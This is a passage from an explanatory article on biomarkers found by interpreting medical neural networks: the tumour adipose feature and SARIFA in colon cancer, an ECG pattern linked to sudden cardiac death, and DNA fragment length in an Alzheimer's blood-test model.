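Not every cluster corresponds to a medical concept. Pathologists described the ten selected clusters, one of which consisted largely of out-of-focus patches of low-grade tumour. This cluster was significantly associated with lower scores in the first validation set but not in the second. The other 190 clusters, which add 16 to 19 percentage points to the explained variance, have no published description.

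### The tumour adipose feature

The network gave one cluster of patches an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches with cancer in the lymph or blood vessels, a recognised danger sign, averaged 1.03. The patches in the top cluster show small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells, which have lost much of the structure of normal bowel tissue, beside a substantial amount of fat. The researchers named this pattern the tumour adipose feature (TAF). The percentage of TAF patches alone predicted death from the cancer with an AUC of 0.66 in the first validation set and 0.68 in the second. The whole network had an AUC of 0.69 in the second set.

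Tumour depth might explain the association between TAF and survival. Much of the fat around the colon lies outside the muscle layer, so a tumour has usually grown deep before it reaches fat, and doctors already knew that deep tumours are more dangerous. TAF was still associated with survival in an analysis of only T3 tumours, which have grown through the muscle but not through the bowel's outer surface. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because T3 tumours vary in depth.

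Five members of the team then tested whether people could recognise TAF. They studied 50 example patches, practised on 50 more with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of them from the TAF cluster. The two pathologists matched the clustering algorithm's labels 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and the ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's reached only 66%. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the algorithm, so they may have shared a slightly different idea of the feature.

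### The test in Monza

Recognising TAF in a patch is easier than scoring a whole tumour, which may fill many slides. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the harder task on 258 patients from San Gerardo Hospital in Monza, Italy, 119 with stage II colon cancer and 139 with stage III.

Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, studied the example patches from Graz and practised on other archived cases. They then examined every glass slide that contained tumour, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each pathologist independently scored TAF in each patient as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal or widespread, and the two then settled their disagreements together.

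The researchers had decided in advance to count TAF as present if it was multifocal or widespread. The table gives stage-adjusted hazard ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The last three rows compare each amount of TAF with none.

| TAF | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, by the preset threshold | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
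| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The preset analysis succeeded for overall survival, but only widespread TAF showed any sign of added risk. Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). The hazard ratio for widespread TAF hardly changed after further adjustment for age, grade and other features, to 1.79. The researchers' chosen threshold therefore grouped high-risk patients with others who did no worse than those without TAF. However, the groups with unifocal and multifocal TAF were small, and their wide confidence intervals do not rule out a real effect.

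The result for death from colorectal cancer was not significant at the preset threshold. The hazard ratio was higher than for death from any cause, as expected of a tumour marker, but only 36 of the 123 deaths were counted as cancer deaths. L'Imperio and colleagues warn that this count of 36 may be too low because of missing records.

### Why 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.69

If two pathologists often score the same tumour differently, a patient's risk category depends on who reads the slides. A marker that people judge by eye is therefore usable only if observers agree. In Monza, the pathologists initially chose the same one of the four scores in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90%.

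That 90% overstates their skill, because two people who both say "not widespread" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose each pathologist calls 20% of cases widespread, at random. Both will say "widespread" in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of cases, and both will say "not widespread" in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. They will agree in 68% of cases without looking at a slide. The most they could gain over chance is 32 percentage points, and they gained 22:

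$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.69$$

This matches the published kappa. (The 20% is a round figure for illustration. After the pathologists had settled their disagreements, 24% of cases were widespread, and using that share for both readers would give 0.73.)

Kappa depends heavily on how common the feature is. Agreement of 90% would give a kappa of 0.80 if each reader called half the cases widespread. It would give a kappa slightly below zero if each called only 5% widespread, because chance alone would then produce 90.5% agreement.

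A kappa of 0.69 is good by the standards of pathology. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer in the lymph or blood vessels on routine slides, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, where single cells or tiny clusters break away from the tumour. Pathologists already use both features. But the Monza figure comes from two colleagues who had trained together, and the hazard ratios are based on their joint scores, so one pathologist working alone might get weaker results.

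Agreement also says nothing about medical value. Readers would probably agree very well on which patches are out of focus.

### A marker that pathologists found without a network

In the year TAF appeared, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar feature they had seen under the microscope and called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. As Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024) explain in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, an advancing tumour usually provokes the body to form fibrous tissue around it. In a SARIFA-positive tumour, this tissue is missing in at least one place, and a gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells. The minimum of five distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding, which covers clusters of up to four cells. Checking a slide for SARIFA took 21.6 seconds on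 average.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compared the two markers in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024). Of 175 TAF patches from the Graz study, 117 (67%) met the SARIFA definition, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 patches without TAF did. In most of the TAF patches that did not meet it, the tumour cells were close to fat but some tissue or mucus lay in between.

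They tested whether closeness without contact matters, using 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. TAF was present in 45 of them, and these patients' survival was not significantly shorter than that of the other 93. The danger may therefore come from direct contact, though the comparison was too small to rule out an effect of closeness.

The two markers also differ in how much of the pattern must be present to matter. One spot makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, but in Monza one spot of TAF carried no visible risk. Märkl and colleagues write that for TAF, as for SARIFA in stomach cancer, survival differs most between tumours with none and tumours with some. The Monza figures do not support this. Perhaps many of the small areas of TAF lacked direct contact between tumour cells and fat, but nobody has rescored the Monza slides to check.

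### Fat metabolism

The Augsburg group thinks the tumour cells take fatty acids from the fat cells they touch and use them as fuel and building material. In line with this, Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes, *CD36* and *FABP4*, were more active in tumours with TAF. The *CD36* protein brings fatty acids into cells, and the *FABP4* protein binds them there. Patients whose tumours had high activity of either gene also tended to do worse.

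This evidence is weaker than it seems because the measurements came from whole pieces of tissue. Fat cells themselves make large amounts of both proteins, so a sample with more fat will show more activity even if the tumour cells have not changed. Märkl and colleagues report better evidence from stomach cancer, where measurements of separate tissue compartments showed raised *FABP4* in the tumour cells as well. They also found no link between SARIFA and body mass index, so the marker does not simply identify overweight patients.

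### SARIFA in larger groups of patients

In *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer* (2025), Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues studied 1,726 patients from the Netherlands Cohort Study, of whom 29% were SARIFA-positive. The hazard ratio for death from colorectal cancer, comparing SARIFA-positive with SARIFA-negative patients, was 2.76 before adjusting for stage, grade and other factors and 1.59 after. Much of the raw difference therefore arose because SARIFA-positive cancers were more advanced.

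The researchers tested whether SARIFA adds anything to the molecular tests that many hospitals already run. These tests detect mutations in the *BRAF* and *RAS* genes and faults in mismatch repair, the system that corrects copying errors in DNA. SARIFA-positive patients did worse than SARIFA-negative patients with or without either kind of mutation, and also when mismatch repair worked normally, with adjusted hazard ratios between 1.47 and 1.78. When repair was faulty, the hazard ratio was 1.41, but only 46 of these patients were SARIFA-positive and the confidence interval was wide (0.71 to 2.82).

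The study also hints that SARIFA might be a predictive marker, one that identifies who benefits from chemotherapy. Among patients with stage III or IV cancer, treatment after surgery was associated with significantly fewer cancer deaths in the SARIFA-positive group (hazard ratio 0.59) but not in the SARIFA-negative group (0.81). The paper acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not itself significant (p = 0.30) and that doctors had not assigned the treatment at random. Yet *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (Lao, Tian and Guan, 2026) cites the result as showing that the benefit "was confined to SARIFA-positive patients".

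The Dutch study shares several researchers with the Augsburg group, but an independent team in Finland tested the marker in two cohorts with 1,876 patients in total. Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, found adjusted hazard ratios for cancer death of 1.75 and 2.09. Eight examiners who scored 30 cases agreed with an average kappa of 0.80. SARIFA-positive tumours had also grown deeper into the fat, and the survival models did not adjust for this depth in millimetres. The association held among T3 and T4 tumours alone, but depth remains a possible confounder for SARIFA, as it does for TAF.

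### Confirmation and lost novelty

The overlap with SARIFA is good evidence that TAF is real. The two groups used different patients and different methods, so a quirk of the Graz scanner or a flaw in the network cannot explain what the Augsburg pathologists saw. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had made the comparison, but originators of both markers co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the two people who reviewed the patches belonged to the SARIFA team. The agreement also doesn't show why the pattern is associated with survival, since depth of growth could confound both groups' results in the same way.

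The network's achievement is smaller because people found nearly the same pattern without it. But both discoveries came in 2021, so the network still found something that pathologists did not routinely look for at the time.

Since then, SARIFA has become the better-tested marker. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) found eight independent cohorts with adjusted survival results, whereas the published test of pathologist-scored TAF covers a single hospital. SARIFA is also easier to define, because pathologists can see whether cells touch but would need an agreed distance to decide whether they are close. If one of the two enters routine practice, it will probably be SARIFA.

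### What keeps both out of routine use

Both markers need only the slides that pathologists already have, so cost is not the obstacle. The 2026 meta-analysis by Reitsam and colleagues found a hazard ratio for cancer death of 1.77 across seven cohorts with 5,932 patients. But all the studies were retrospective, and the researchers call for prospective ones. Lao and colleagues, who pooled an overlapping set of studies, rated the certainty of the evidence on overall survival as moderate.

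TAF still has no agreed scoring guideline. Scoring SARIFA requires a slide that shows where the tumour meets the fat. In the Dutch study, about a fifth of patients had no usable result, mostly because the only slide available was unsuitable. Hospitals usually have more slides per patient, so this should matter less in practice. According to *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (2025), the World Health Organization, in its classification, asks pathologists to report tumour budding, grade and histological subtype, while SARIFA is still a new feature.

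The larger gap is the lack of evidence that acting on either marker helps patients. There is now some evidence of this kind for a competing test, which detects fragments of tumour DNA that remain in the blood after surgery. *Chemotherapy for patients with circulating tumour DNA-positive, stage II colon cancer (CIRCULATE)* (Folprecht, Stasik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used this test to select patients for chemotherapy. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that cancer returned within three years in 19% of the DNA-positive patients who received chemotherapy and 62% of those randomised to observation. That analysis covered only 36 patients, but it provides direct evidence about whom to treat, which retrospective studies of SARIFA cannot.

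A cheaper first step would be to score stored slides from a completed trial that randomised patients to chemotherapy or observation. Researchers have already done this for the amount of connective tissue in the tumour, using slides from the QUASAR trial. The amount of connective tissue predicted which cancers would return, but not which patients would benefit from chemotherapy.

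## An electrocardiogram pattern linked to sudden cardiac death

In sudden cardiac death, the heart's lower chambers usually fall into a fast or chaotic rhythm, called ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation, and stop pumping blood. An implanted defibrillator can detect the rhythm and end it with a shock. These devices have existed since 1980, but doctors have to decide who needs one before the rhythm appears.

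Doctors decide who should get a defibrillator mostly by the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. An ultrasound scan measures it, and 35% or less counts as reduced. This criterion misses most people who die suddenly, since most of them never had the scan, and most of those who did had a result above 35%. In addition, two-thirds of the defibrillators given for a reduced ejection fraction never deliver a life-saving shock.

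In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (2026), Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues looked for a better criterion in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. They trained a network to predict sudden death and then extracted a pattern from it. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the five authors, also co-wrote the mug-shot study and had previously worked with Ziad Obermeyer on a network that predicts pain from knee X-rays.

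### Swedish ECGs and a locked dataset

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has 12 leads, each showing the voltage along a different direction through the body. The team obtained all 441,614 ECGs recorded from 2010 to 2016 in Region Halland, a public health system in Sweden, except those of 12 patients who had opted out of research. They linked the recordings to health records and death certificates. They counted a death as sudden cardiac death if the certificate listed a cardiac or ill-defined cause and the patient died outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission.

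Before any analysis, the researchers set aside a random 40% of the patients in what they call a lockbox. They developed the network on the other 60%, then retrained it on all of those patients. They opened the lockbox only after they had frozen the network and *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. This is a stricter safeguard than an ordinary held-out set, which researchers may check many times while they revise a paper. The AUC was 0.837 in the version that the referees read and 0.872 in the lockbox.

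The main results cover 113,072 lockbox ECGs from 35,417 patients under 80 who had no defibrillator. Older patients have more complications from defibrillator surgery and are more likely to die of something else. But the age limit leaves out about three-quarters of the region's sudden cardiac deaths, and only 143 of the lockbox patients under 80 died suddenly within a year of an ECG.

The network is a 64-layer ResNet, a common design. Its layers slide small filters along the recording, and each filter responds to a short wave shape. The layers come in pairs, and each pair adds its output to its input, which makes a network this deep easier to train.

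Training combined three tasks. In all patients, the network predicted sudden cardiac death over several periods. In patients who had died within a year of the ECG, it learned to separate sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths. In patients with an ultrasound result, it predicted whether the ejection fraction was reduced. The second task matters because a network trained only on the first could do well by detecting frailty of any kind. A logistic regression then converted the output into a one-year probability of sudden cardiac death.

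### The high-risk group

To turn probabilities into a decision, the team took a cut-off from six trials that had randomised patients to receive a defibrillator or not. In the median trial, 4.9% of the control group died suddenly each year, so doctors had considered a defibrillator a reasonable option at that level of risk. The team chose the largest group of ECGs whose risk had a confidence interval entirely above 4.9%. This group made up 2.2% of the sample, and 7.0% of its ECGs were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 9.5%).

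| Group | Share of ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk ECG | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Reduced ejection fraction | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| High-risk ECG only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Reduced ejection fraction only | 1.6% | 3.4% |

(The shares in the last three rows follow from the published overlap. "High-risk ECG only" includes patients whose ejection fraction nobody had measured.)

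The two criteria identify mostly different people, since 86.1% of the high-risk ECGs came from patients without a known reduced ejection fraction. One such patient was a 75-year-old woman who went to an emergency department after several spells of light-headedness. Doctors found ventricular tachycardia, but her ejection fraction was 50% and her coronary arteries were clear. She died suddenly while waiting for a defibrillator. The network would have put her in the high-risk group based on a routine ECG taken four months before the emergency visit.

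Most sudden cardiac deaths occur outside the high-risk group. According to the published figures, that group contains only about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden cardiac death, compared with roughly 15% for reduced ejection fraction.

The researchers also compared the network with a standard ten-year cardiovascular risk score (AUC 0.697) and an earlier ECG network for heart disease (AUC 0.655). Neither was designed to predict sudden death, so both are weak benchmarks. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) describes a more comparable network, trained on ECGs from 1,796 people in the Portland area who later died suddenly. Obermeyer's team doubts that models built on small case–control datasets can screen whole populations. In May 2026, UW Medicine reported on a third group's models, which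 predict cardiac arrest from ECGs, health records or both in a US population of about 1.7 million.

### When the death certificate is wrong

Most people who die suddenly have no recording of their heart rhythm at the time, so the cause listed on the death certificate is partly a guess. A stroke or a lung clot can also kill within minutes, and a doctor may attribute the death to the heart. Some studies have found that death certificates agree well with detailed investigations, while others have found that they misclassify many deaths from other causes as sudden cardiac deaths. A network trained on labels from these certificates might learn to predict deaths that a defibrillator could not prevent. The AUC would not show this if the test labels contained the same errors.

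The best check on this came from a hospital in Taiwan, where staff had investigated 257 cardiac arrests individually, using medical records and interviews with relatives and ambulance crews, and attributed 96 of them to an arrhythmia. Obermeyer and colleagues applied the unmodified network to each patient's most recent earlier ECG, typically about a year old. It distinguished patients who later had arrhythmic arrests from 4,011 other emergency patients with an AUC of 0.767. For arrests from other causes, such as lung failure, the AUC was 0.582. If the network had only learned to recognise people close to death, the two AUCs should have been similar.

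The evidence from Swedish health records was less clear. The rate of recorded ventricular arrhythmias rose with predicted risk. But according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee noticed that recorded arrhythmias made up a shrinking share of all events among the highest-risk patients, and asked whether the network was picking up more deaths from other causes in that group. The researchers replied that when a patient dies at once, there is no chance to record the arrhythmia. In their simulation, testing the riskiest tenth of patients about 10% less often was enough to produce the same pattern. This shows only that missing records could explain the pattern.

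### The test in California

The US data came from Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, through the company Dandelion Health. Obermeyer and Gossen disclose in *The reinvention of medicine with AI* that Obermeyer is Dandelion's chief science officer. The 251,858 US ECGs came from a different manufacturer's system than the Swedish ones, so a quirk of the Swedish equipment is unlikely to explain a good result on the US data.

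Causes of death were not available for the US patients, so the researchers used recorded ventricular arrhythmias as the outcome. The model's AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.717 for the same outcome in Sweden. One referee found it odd that the model did better in the US than in Sweden, where it was developed. The researchers replied that US hospitals look harder for these arrhythmias because they earn more when they document them, and that risk varies more among US patients. At the same predicted risk, US patients were six times as likely as Swedish patients to have a recorded diagnosis. This supports the first explanation, but it also means that the two countries' arrhythmia rates are not comparable.

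The same referee suggested moving the foreign tests to the supplement or dropping them, because the patients and outcomes differed so much from the Swedish ones. The researchers kept them, arguing that every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws and that a model that does well on several is more credible.

The other referee asked how a new hospital would choose a cut-off. In the first version, the researchers had taken the riskiest 1.8% in each country, which a hospital cannot do without knowing how risk is distributed among its patients. They then applied the Swedish cut-off unchanged, and it put 22.6% of the US ECGs in the high-risk group. An arrhythmia followed within a year in 10.9% of these. After the final retraining, the same rule selected 3.4% of the ECGs, with an arrhythmia rate of 25.7%. The size of the group changed more than sixfold between two versions of one model, so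 a hospital would be wise to check the cut-off on its own patients before using it.

### Would a defibrillator help?

Some of the high-risk patients in Sweden already had defibrillators. The researchers used a regression to test whether these patients died less often than expected:

$$y = a + bH + cD + d\,(H \times D) + \text{age and sex terms}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient died suddenly within a year and 0 otherwise, $H$ is 1 for a high-risk ECG, and $D$ is 1 if the patient had a defibrillator. The coefficient $d$ is the death rate among patients with both a high-risk ECG and a defibrillator, minus the rate expected from the separate effects of $H$ and $D$. The expected rate was 6.65%, and $d$ was −3.62 percentage points, a reduction of 54.4%. The same method gave a reduction of 67.5% for patients with a reduced ejection fraction, within the 50% to 88% range found in randomised trials.

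One referee doubted the method because, in the paper's first version, low-risk patients with defibrillators died suddenly more often than those without, but had lower overall mortality. The researchers explained that doctors give defibrillators to people who seem likely to die suddenly, and that the ECG score and ejection fraction only partly capture what makes them seem at risk. In the final version, the difference in sudden deaths is close to zero.

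Among high-risk patients, those with defibrillators had a rate of death from any cause 12.6 percentage points lower than expected. That is almost twice the expected rate of sudden cardiac death, so preventing those deaths could account for only about half of the difference. The rest may be because doctors chose patients who were fit enough to be worth operating on. Obermeyer and colleagues warn about unmeasured confounding and call the result suggestive.

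The same regressions imply that about 36% of high-risk patients of average age and sex without a defibrillator died within a year, but only about 7% died suddenly. For patients with a reduced ejection fraction, the figures are about 15% and 4%. The analysis counts ECGs, so a very ill patient with many recordings counts many times. The high-risk ECG group has a higher rate of sudden death than the reduced ejection fraction group, but sudden deaths make up a smaller share of all its deaths. A defibrillator does not prevent deaths from cancer or from heart failure in which the heartbeat stays regular.

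### Morphing a heartbeat

On an ECG, each heartbeat has a small P wave, then a tall, narrow group of waves called the QRS complex, then a rounded T wave. The QRS complex forms as the electrical signal spreads through the heart's lower chambers. Its upward peak is the R wave, and the dip that follows is the S wave.

A saliency map had marked the end of the QRS complex as important without showing what was unusual about it. Directly comparing ECGs from people who died with ECGs from survivors was not much help either, because they differ in many ways that have nothing to do with risk. The researchers therefore made counterfactual heartbeats:

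1. They cut the recordings into single beats, each shown in all 12 leads, and retrained the risk network on these.
2. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a beat into 512 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the beat from them. Instead of one exact point, the encoder gives a small range of values, and training keeps these ranges close together. As a result, neighbouring points usually decode to similar, realistic beats. *Electrocardiogram Generation and Feature Extraction Using a Variational Autoencoder* (2020) had already proposed the technique for creating synthetic ECGs.
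3. They encoded a real beat and calculated how the predicted risk would respond to a slight change in each of the 512 numbers.
4. They moved all the numbers a little in the direction that raised the risk most, decoded the result into a new beat, and started again from there.

If $z_t$ is the list of numbers after $t$ steps, $G$ the decoder, $r$ the risk network and $\eta$ the size of the step, then each round calculates

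$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\nabla_z\, r\big(G(z_t)\big)$$

The procedure stopped after 2,000 rounds or when the beat reached the 90th percentile of risk. The decoder is meant to keep the beats plausible, because without it the easiest way to raise the score might be to add a jagged shape that no heart could produce.

The team morphed 56 randomly chosen beats, and each took hours. StylEx, the method that Google researchers applied to retinal photographs, changes one visual property at a time. The morphs change all 512 numbers together, so several changes appear at once and viewers cannot tell which raised the risk most. The stopping point is another limitation, because the high-risk group starts at about the 98th percentile and the morphs may not show what distinguishes those patients from others in the top tenth.

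Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. The overall direction of the electrical signal rotated to the left, and the R wave grew more slowly than normal across the chest leads. Both are known to accompany heart disease caused by narrowed arteries. The unfamiliar change was in aVL, a lead that records the heart's signal from the direction of the left shoulder. In the low-risk beat, the line drops steeply from the R peak into a sharp S wave, but in the high-risk beat the end of the descent is slurred and the S wave is missing.

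### Turning the slur into a formula

"Slurred" is a matter of judgement, so the researchers replaced it with two averages that anyone can compute from a digital ECG. They take the voltages $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_n$ from the R peak to the end of the QRS complex. The first difference is the change from one reading to the next, and the second difference is the change in that change. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the averages are

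$$D_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i - v_{i-1}| \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} |v_i - 2v_{i-1} + v_{i-2}|$$

Two invented series of six readings, in millivolts, show how this works. (A real recording has 500 readings a second.)

| | Steep, with an S wave | Slurred |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages | 1.0, 0.5, −0.2, −0.4, −0.2, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.45, 0.25, 0.1, 0.0 |
| First differences | −0.5, −0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.3, −0.25, −0.2, −0.15, −0.1 |
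| Average size ($D_1$) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Second differences | −0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Average size ($D_2$) | 0.275 | 0.05 |

The steep line travels further because it dips below zero and comes back, and it changes speed more abruptly. The slurred line tapers off gradually, which makes both averages lower. Low averages therefore indicate higher risk.

But low voltage can lower the averages too. Halving every voltage in the steep series keeps the shape of the line but halves $D_1$ to 0.18, which is lower than in the slurred series. Obesity and some lung diseases weaken ECG voltages in this way. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers describe adjusting for heart rate, intervals and the direction of the signal, but not for the height of the R wave. Low voltage cannot explain the morphs, in which the R wave in aVL became taller, but it could affect the measure in real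 patients.

### How much the formula explains

The following figures come from the version that the referees read, because the researchers did not repeat the morphing in the lockbox.

| Predictor | AUC | Sudden cardiac death within a year, riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| $D_2$ in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Network trained on aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Network trained on all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

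The average rate was 0.5%, so the measure carries some information. But its AUC covers only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and the full network. Even within aVL, a network finds far more than the two averages do, and the rest has not been described. The researchers say that the averages are a rough proxy for the slur, and that the slur is only part of what the network uses. They think the slur is useful because it suggests how sudden death comes about. A doctor could not use the formula in place of the network, since the patients the formula ranks as riskiest die suddenly at about a quarter of the rate of those the network selects.

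One referee found it "almost startling" that a single lead mattered so much and asked how the others performed. Most did about as well. In lead III, $D_2$ had an AUC of 0.63, higher than in aVL, and networks trained on single leads scored between 0.78 and 0.82. The researchers wrote that this had challenged their expectations. They now think people can see the slur most easily in aVL, but that it reflects a process spread throughout the heart muscle. However, all six limb leads, including aVL, are calculated from the same two measurements, so similar results across them are weak evidence that the disease itself is widespread.

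The other referee asked whether the slur added anything to left anterior fascicular block, a known fault in the heart's electrical conduction that rotates the signal to the left. The researchers put both into one regression. When $D_1$ in aVL was one standard deviation lower, the yearly risk of sudden cardiac death was about 0.10 percentage points higher, and the equivalent figure for the rotation was 0.08. Both effects are small, but the slur adds about as much as a sign that cardiologists already know.

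The evidence for $D_2$ is less consistent. In the table sent to the referee, $D_2$ in lead aVL was not significantly associated with sudden death after adjustment, and in three other leads the association was in the opposite direction. The published paper reports significant associations for the new features in Sweden and the United States, and similar but non-significant ones in the smaller Taiwanese sample.

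Doctors have studied electrocardiograms for over a century, so it is difficult to prove that a pattern is new. Obermeyer and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had described the slur before. They distinguish it from several known signs, including a delayed rise to the R peak, which affects the start of the QRS complex instead of the end, and a notched or fragmented QRS complex, which should raise the two averages, not lower them. They also call the slur easy to see, but they do not report how reliably cardiologists can spot it, unlike the pathologists in Monza, who tested this for tumour cells beside fat.

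### Scar tissue as a possible cause

The researchers propose that the slur is produced by fibrosis, thin strands of scar tissue that do not conduct electricity. They imagine a flat sheet of heart muscle with obstacles scattered at random. An electrical wave crossing the sheet splits around each obstacle, and its parts travel in increasingly different directions. A lead aligned with the original wave would record a signal that starts strong and then fades. Fibrosis can also make the heart prone to dangerous rhythms, so it could explain the link between the slur and sudden death.

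They looked for fibrosis in cardiac MRI scans that a small number of the patients already had. In these scans, an injected gadolinium contrast agent lingers in scarred muscle and makes it look bright. Reviewers who did not know the patients' predicted risk found faint, widespread brightening significantly more often in the riskiest tenth. Obermeyer and Gossen report it in 33% of high-risk patients and none of the others.

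This evidence is weak, partly because there were few scans. The patients were also unusual, since doctors order cardiac MRI when they suspect heart disease. In addition, the comparison grouped patients by the network's score rather than by whether they had the slur. It therefore links fibrosis to the network's predictions, which depend on many things, but does not show whether people with the slur have more fibrosis.

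Separate work suggests that scars do affect the ECG, but only weakly. Sharifi, Treu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from VAE Errors to support ECG-based Differential Diagnosis of Myocardial Scar*, studied 300 patients with diseased heart muscle, some of whom had scars on MRI. They measured how abnormal each patient's ECG was by how badly a VAE reconstructed it. The reconstruction errors differed between patients with and without scars in 10 of the 12 leads, but a model that used them to detect scarring had an AUC of only 0.643.

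A biopsy would be a better test, because MRI often misses faint, diffuse fibrosis like this. According to Obermeyer and Gossen, the team is already linking ECGs to biopsy results in Lund. Their slides describe cardiologists' reaction to the fibrosis idea as "meh". The patients' notes give the same impression, since none of the high-risk patients' cardiologists mentioned the brightening after receiving the MRI results.

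### What a trial would have to show

Obermeyer and Gossen describe the next study, which will run the network on stored ECGs in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan, and have a sample of high-risk and low-risk patients wear a monitor for two to four weeks. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that this phase is under way. If the network is right, dangerous rhythms should appear more often in the high-risk patients. That result would address much of the concern about death certificates, but it would not show that a defibrillator prolongs these patients' lives.

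Only a trial that randomises high-risk patients to receive a defibrillator or not can show that, and it should count deaths from every cause, because most deaths in this group are not sudden. Even an established risk factor for sudden death may not identify patients who benefit from a defibrillator. The recent CMR GUIDE trial enrolled patients with one such risk factor, scarring on MRI, and an ejection fraction of 36% to 50%. Current guidelines exclude this group from preventive defibrillators. HCPLive's *ICD Fails to Reduce SCD/HSVA in CMR GUIDE Trial* (2026) reports that defibrillators did not significantly reduce sudden deaths and serious arrhythmias, compared with an implant that only records the heartbeat. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) adds that younger patients appeared to benefit.

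Such a trial of the network would still not test the slur. To test it, someone would have to fix a cut-off for the two averages in advance and apply it to new patients. This is the easiest part of the study for outsiders to repeat, because the formula works on any digital ECG and the Taiwanese data are public. A referee complained that the trained network is not public, and the researchers blamed uncertainty over how European privacy law applies to the network.

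Doctors' published reactions have been cautious. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who led the work on the Portland model, told Scientific American that the research was important but that much more research was needed before doctors could use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) tells primary care clinicians that the results do not yet change practice. Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator because of the network's score alone, and suggests using the score to decide who needs further tests.

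## DNA fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a January 2026 study by Prima Mente and Goodfire, examined Pleiades, a foundation model of human DNA that Prima Mente had adapted to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. Prima Mente develops diagnostic models for brain diseases, and Goodfire makes tools for interpreting neural networks. They concluded that the model relies mostly on the lengths of DNA fragments. The study also produced a simple formula that seems to have kept most of the model's accuracy, but the test set contained only 25 people. By contrast, the formula for the slurred heartbeat predicted sudden death far less well than the network it came from.

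### DNA in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the blood as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with about 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) around each spool and a short linker between spools. Enzymes cut the linkers most easily, so a typical fragment is about 167 base pairs long, the wrapped part plus some linker. A shorter fragment suggests that an enzyme cut into the wrapped part, perhaps because the cell had packed its DNA differently or died in a different way. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths as an early sign of tumours, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried this for Alzheimer's.

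DNA also carries chemical tags called methyl groups that help control which genes are active. Their pattern differs between cell types, so it can indicate what kind of cell a fragment came from. Goodfire expected Pleiades to rely on methylation because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. But the evidence from blood was mixed. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a pilot study of Finnish twins, found no methylation marker significantly associated with memory.

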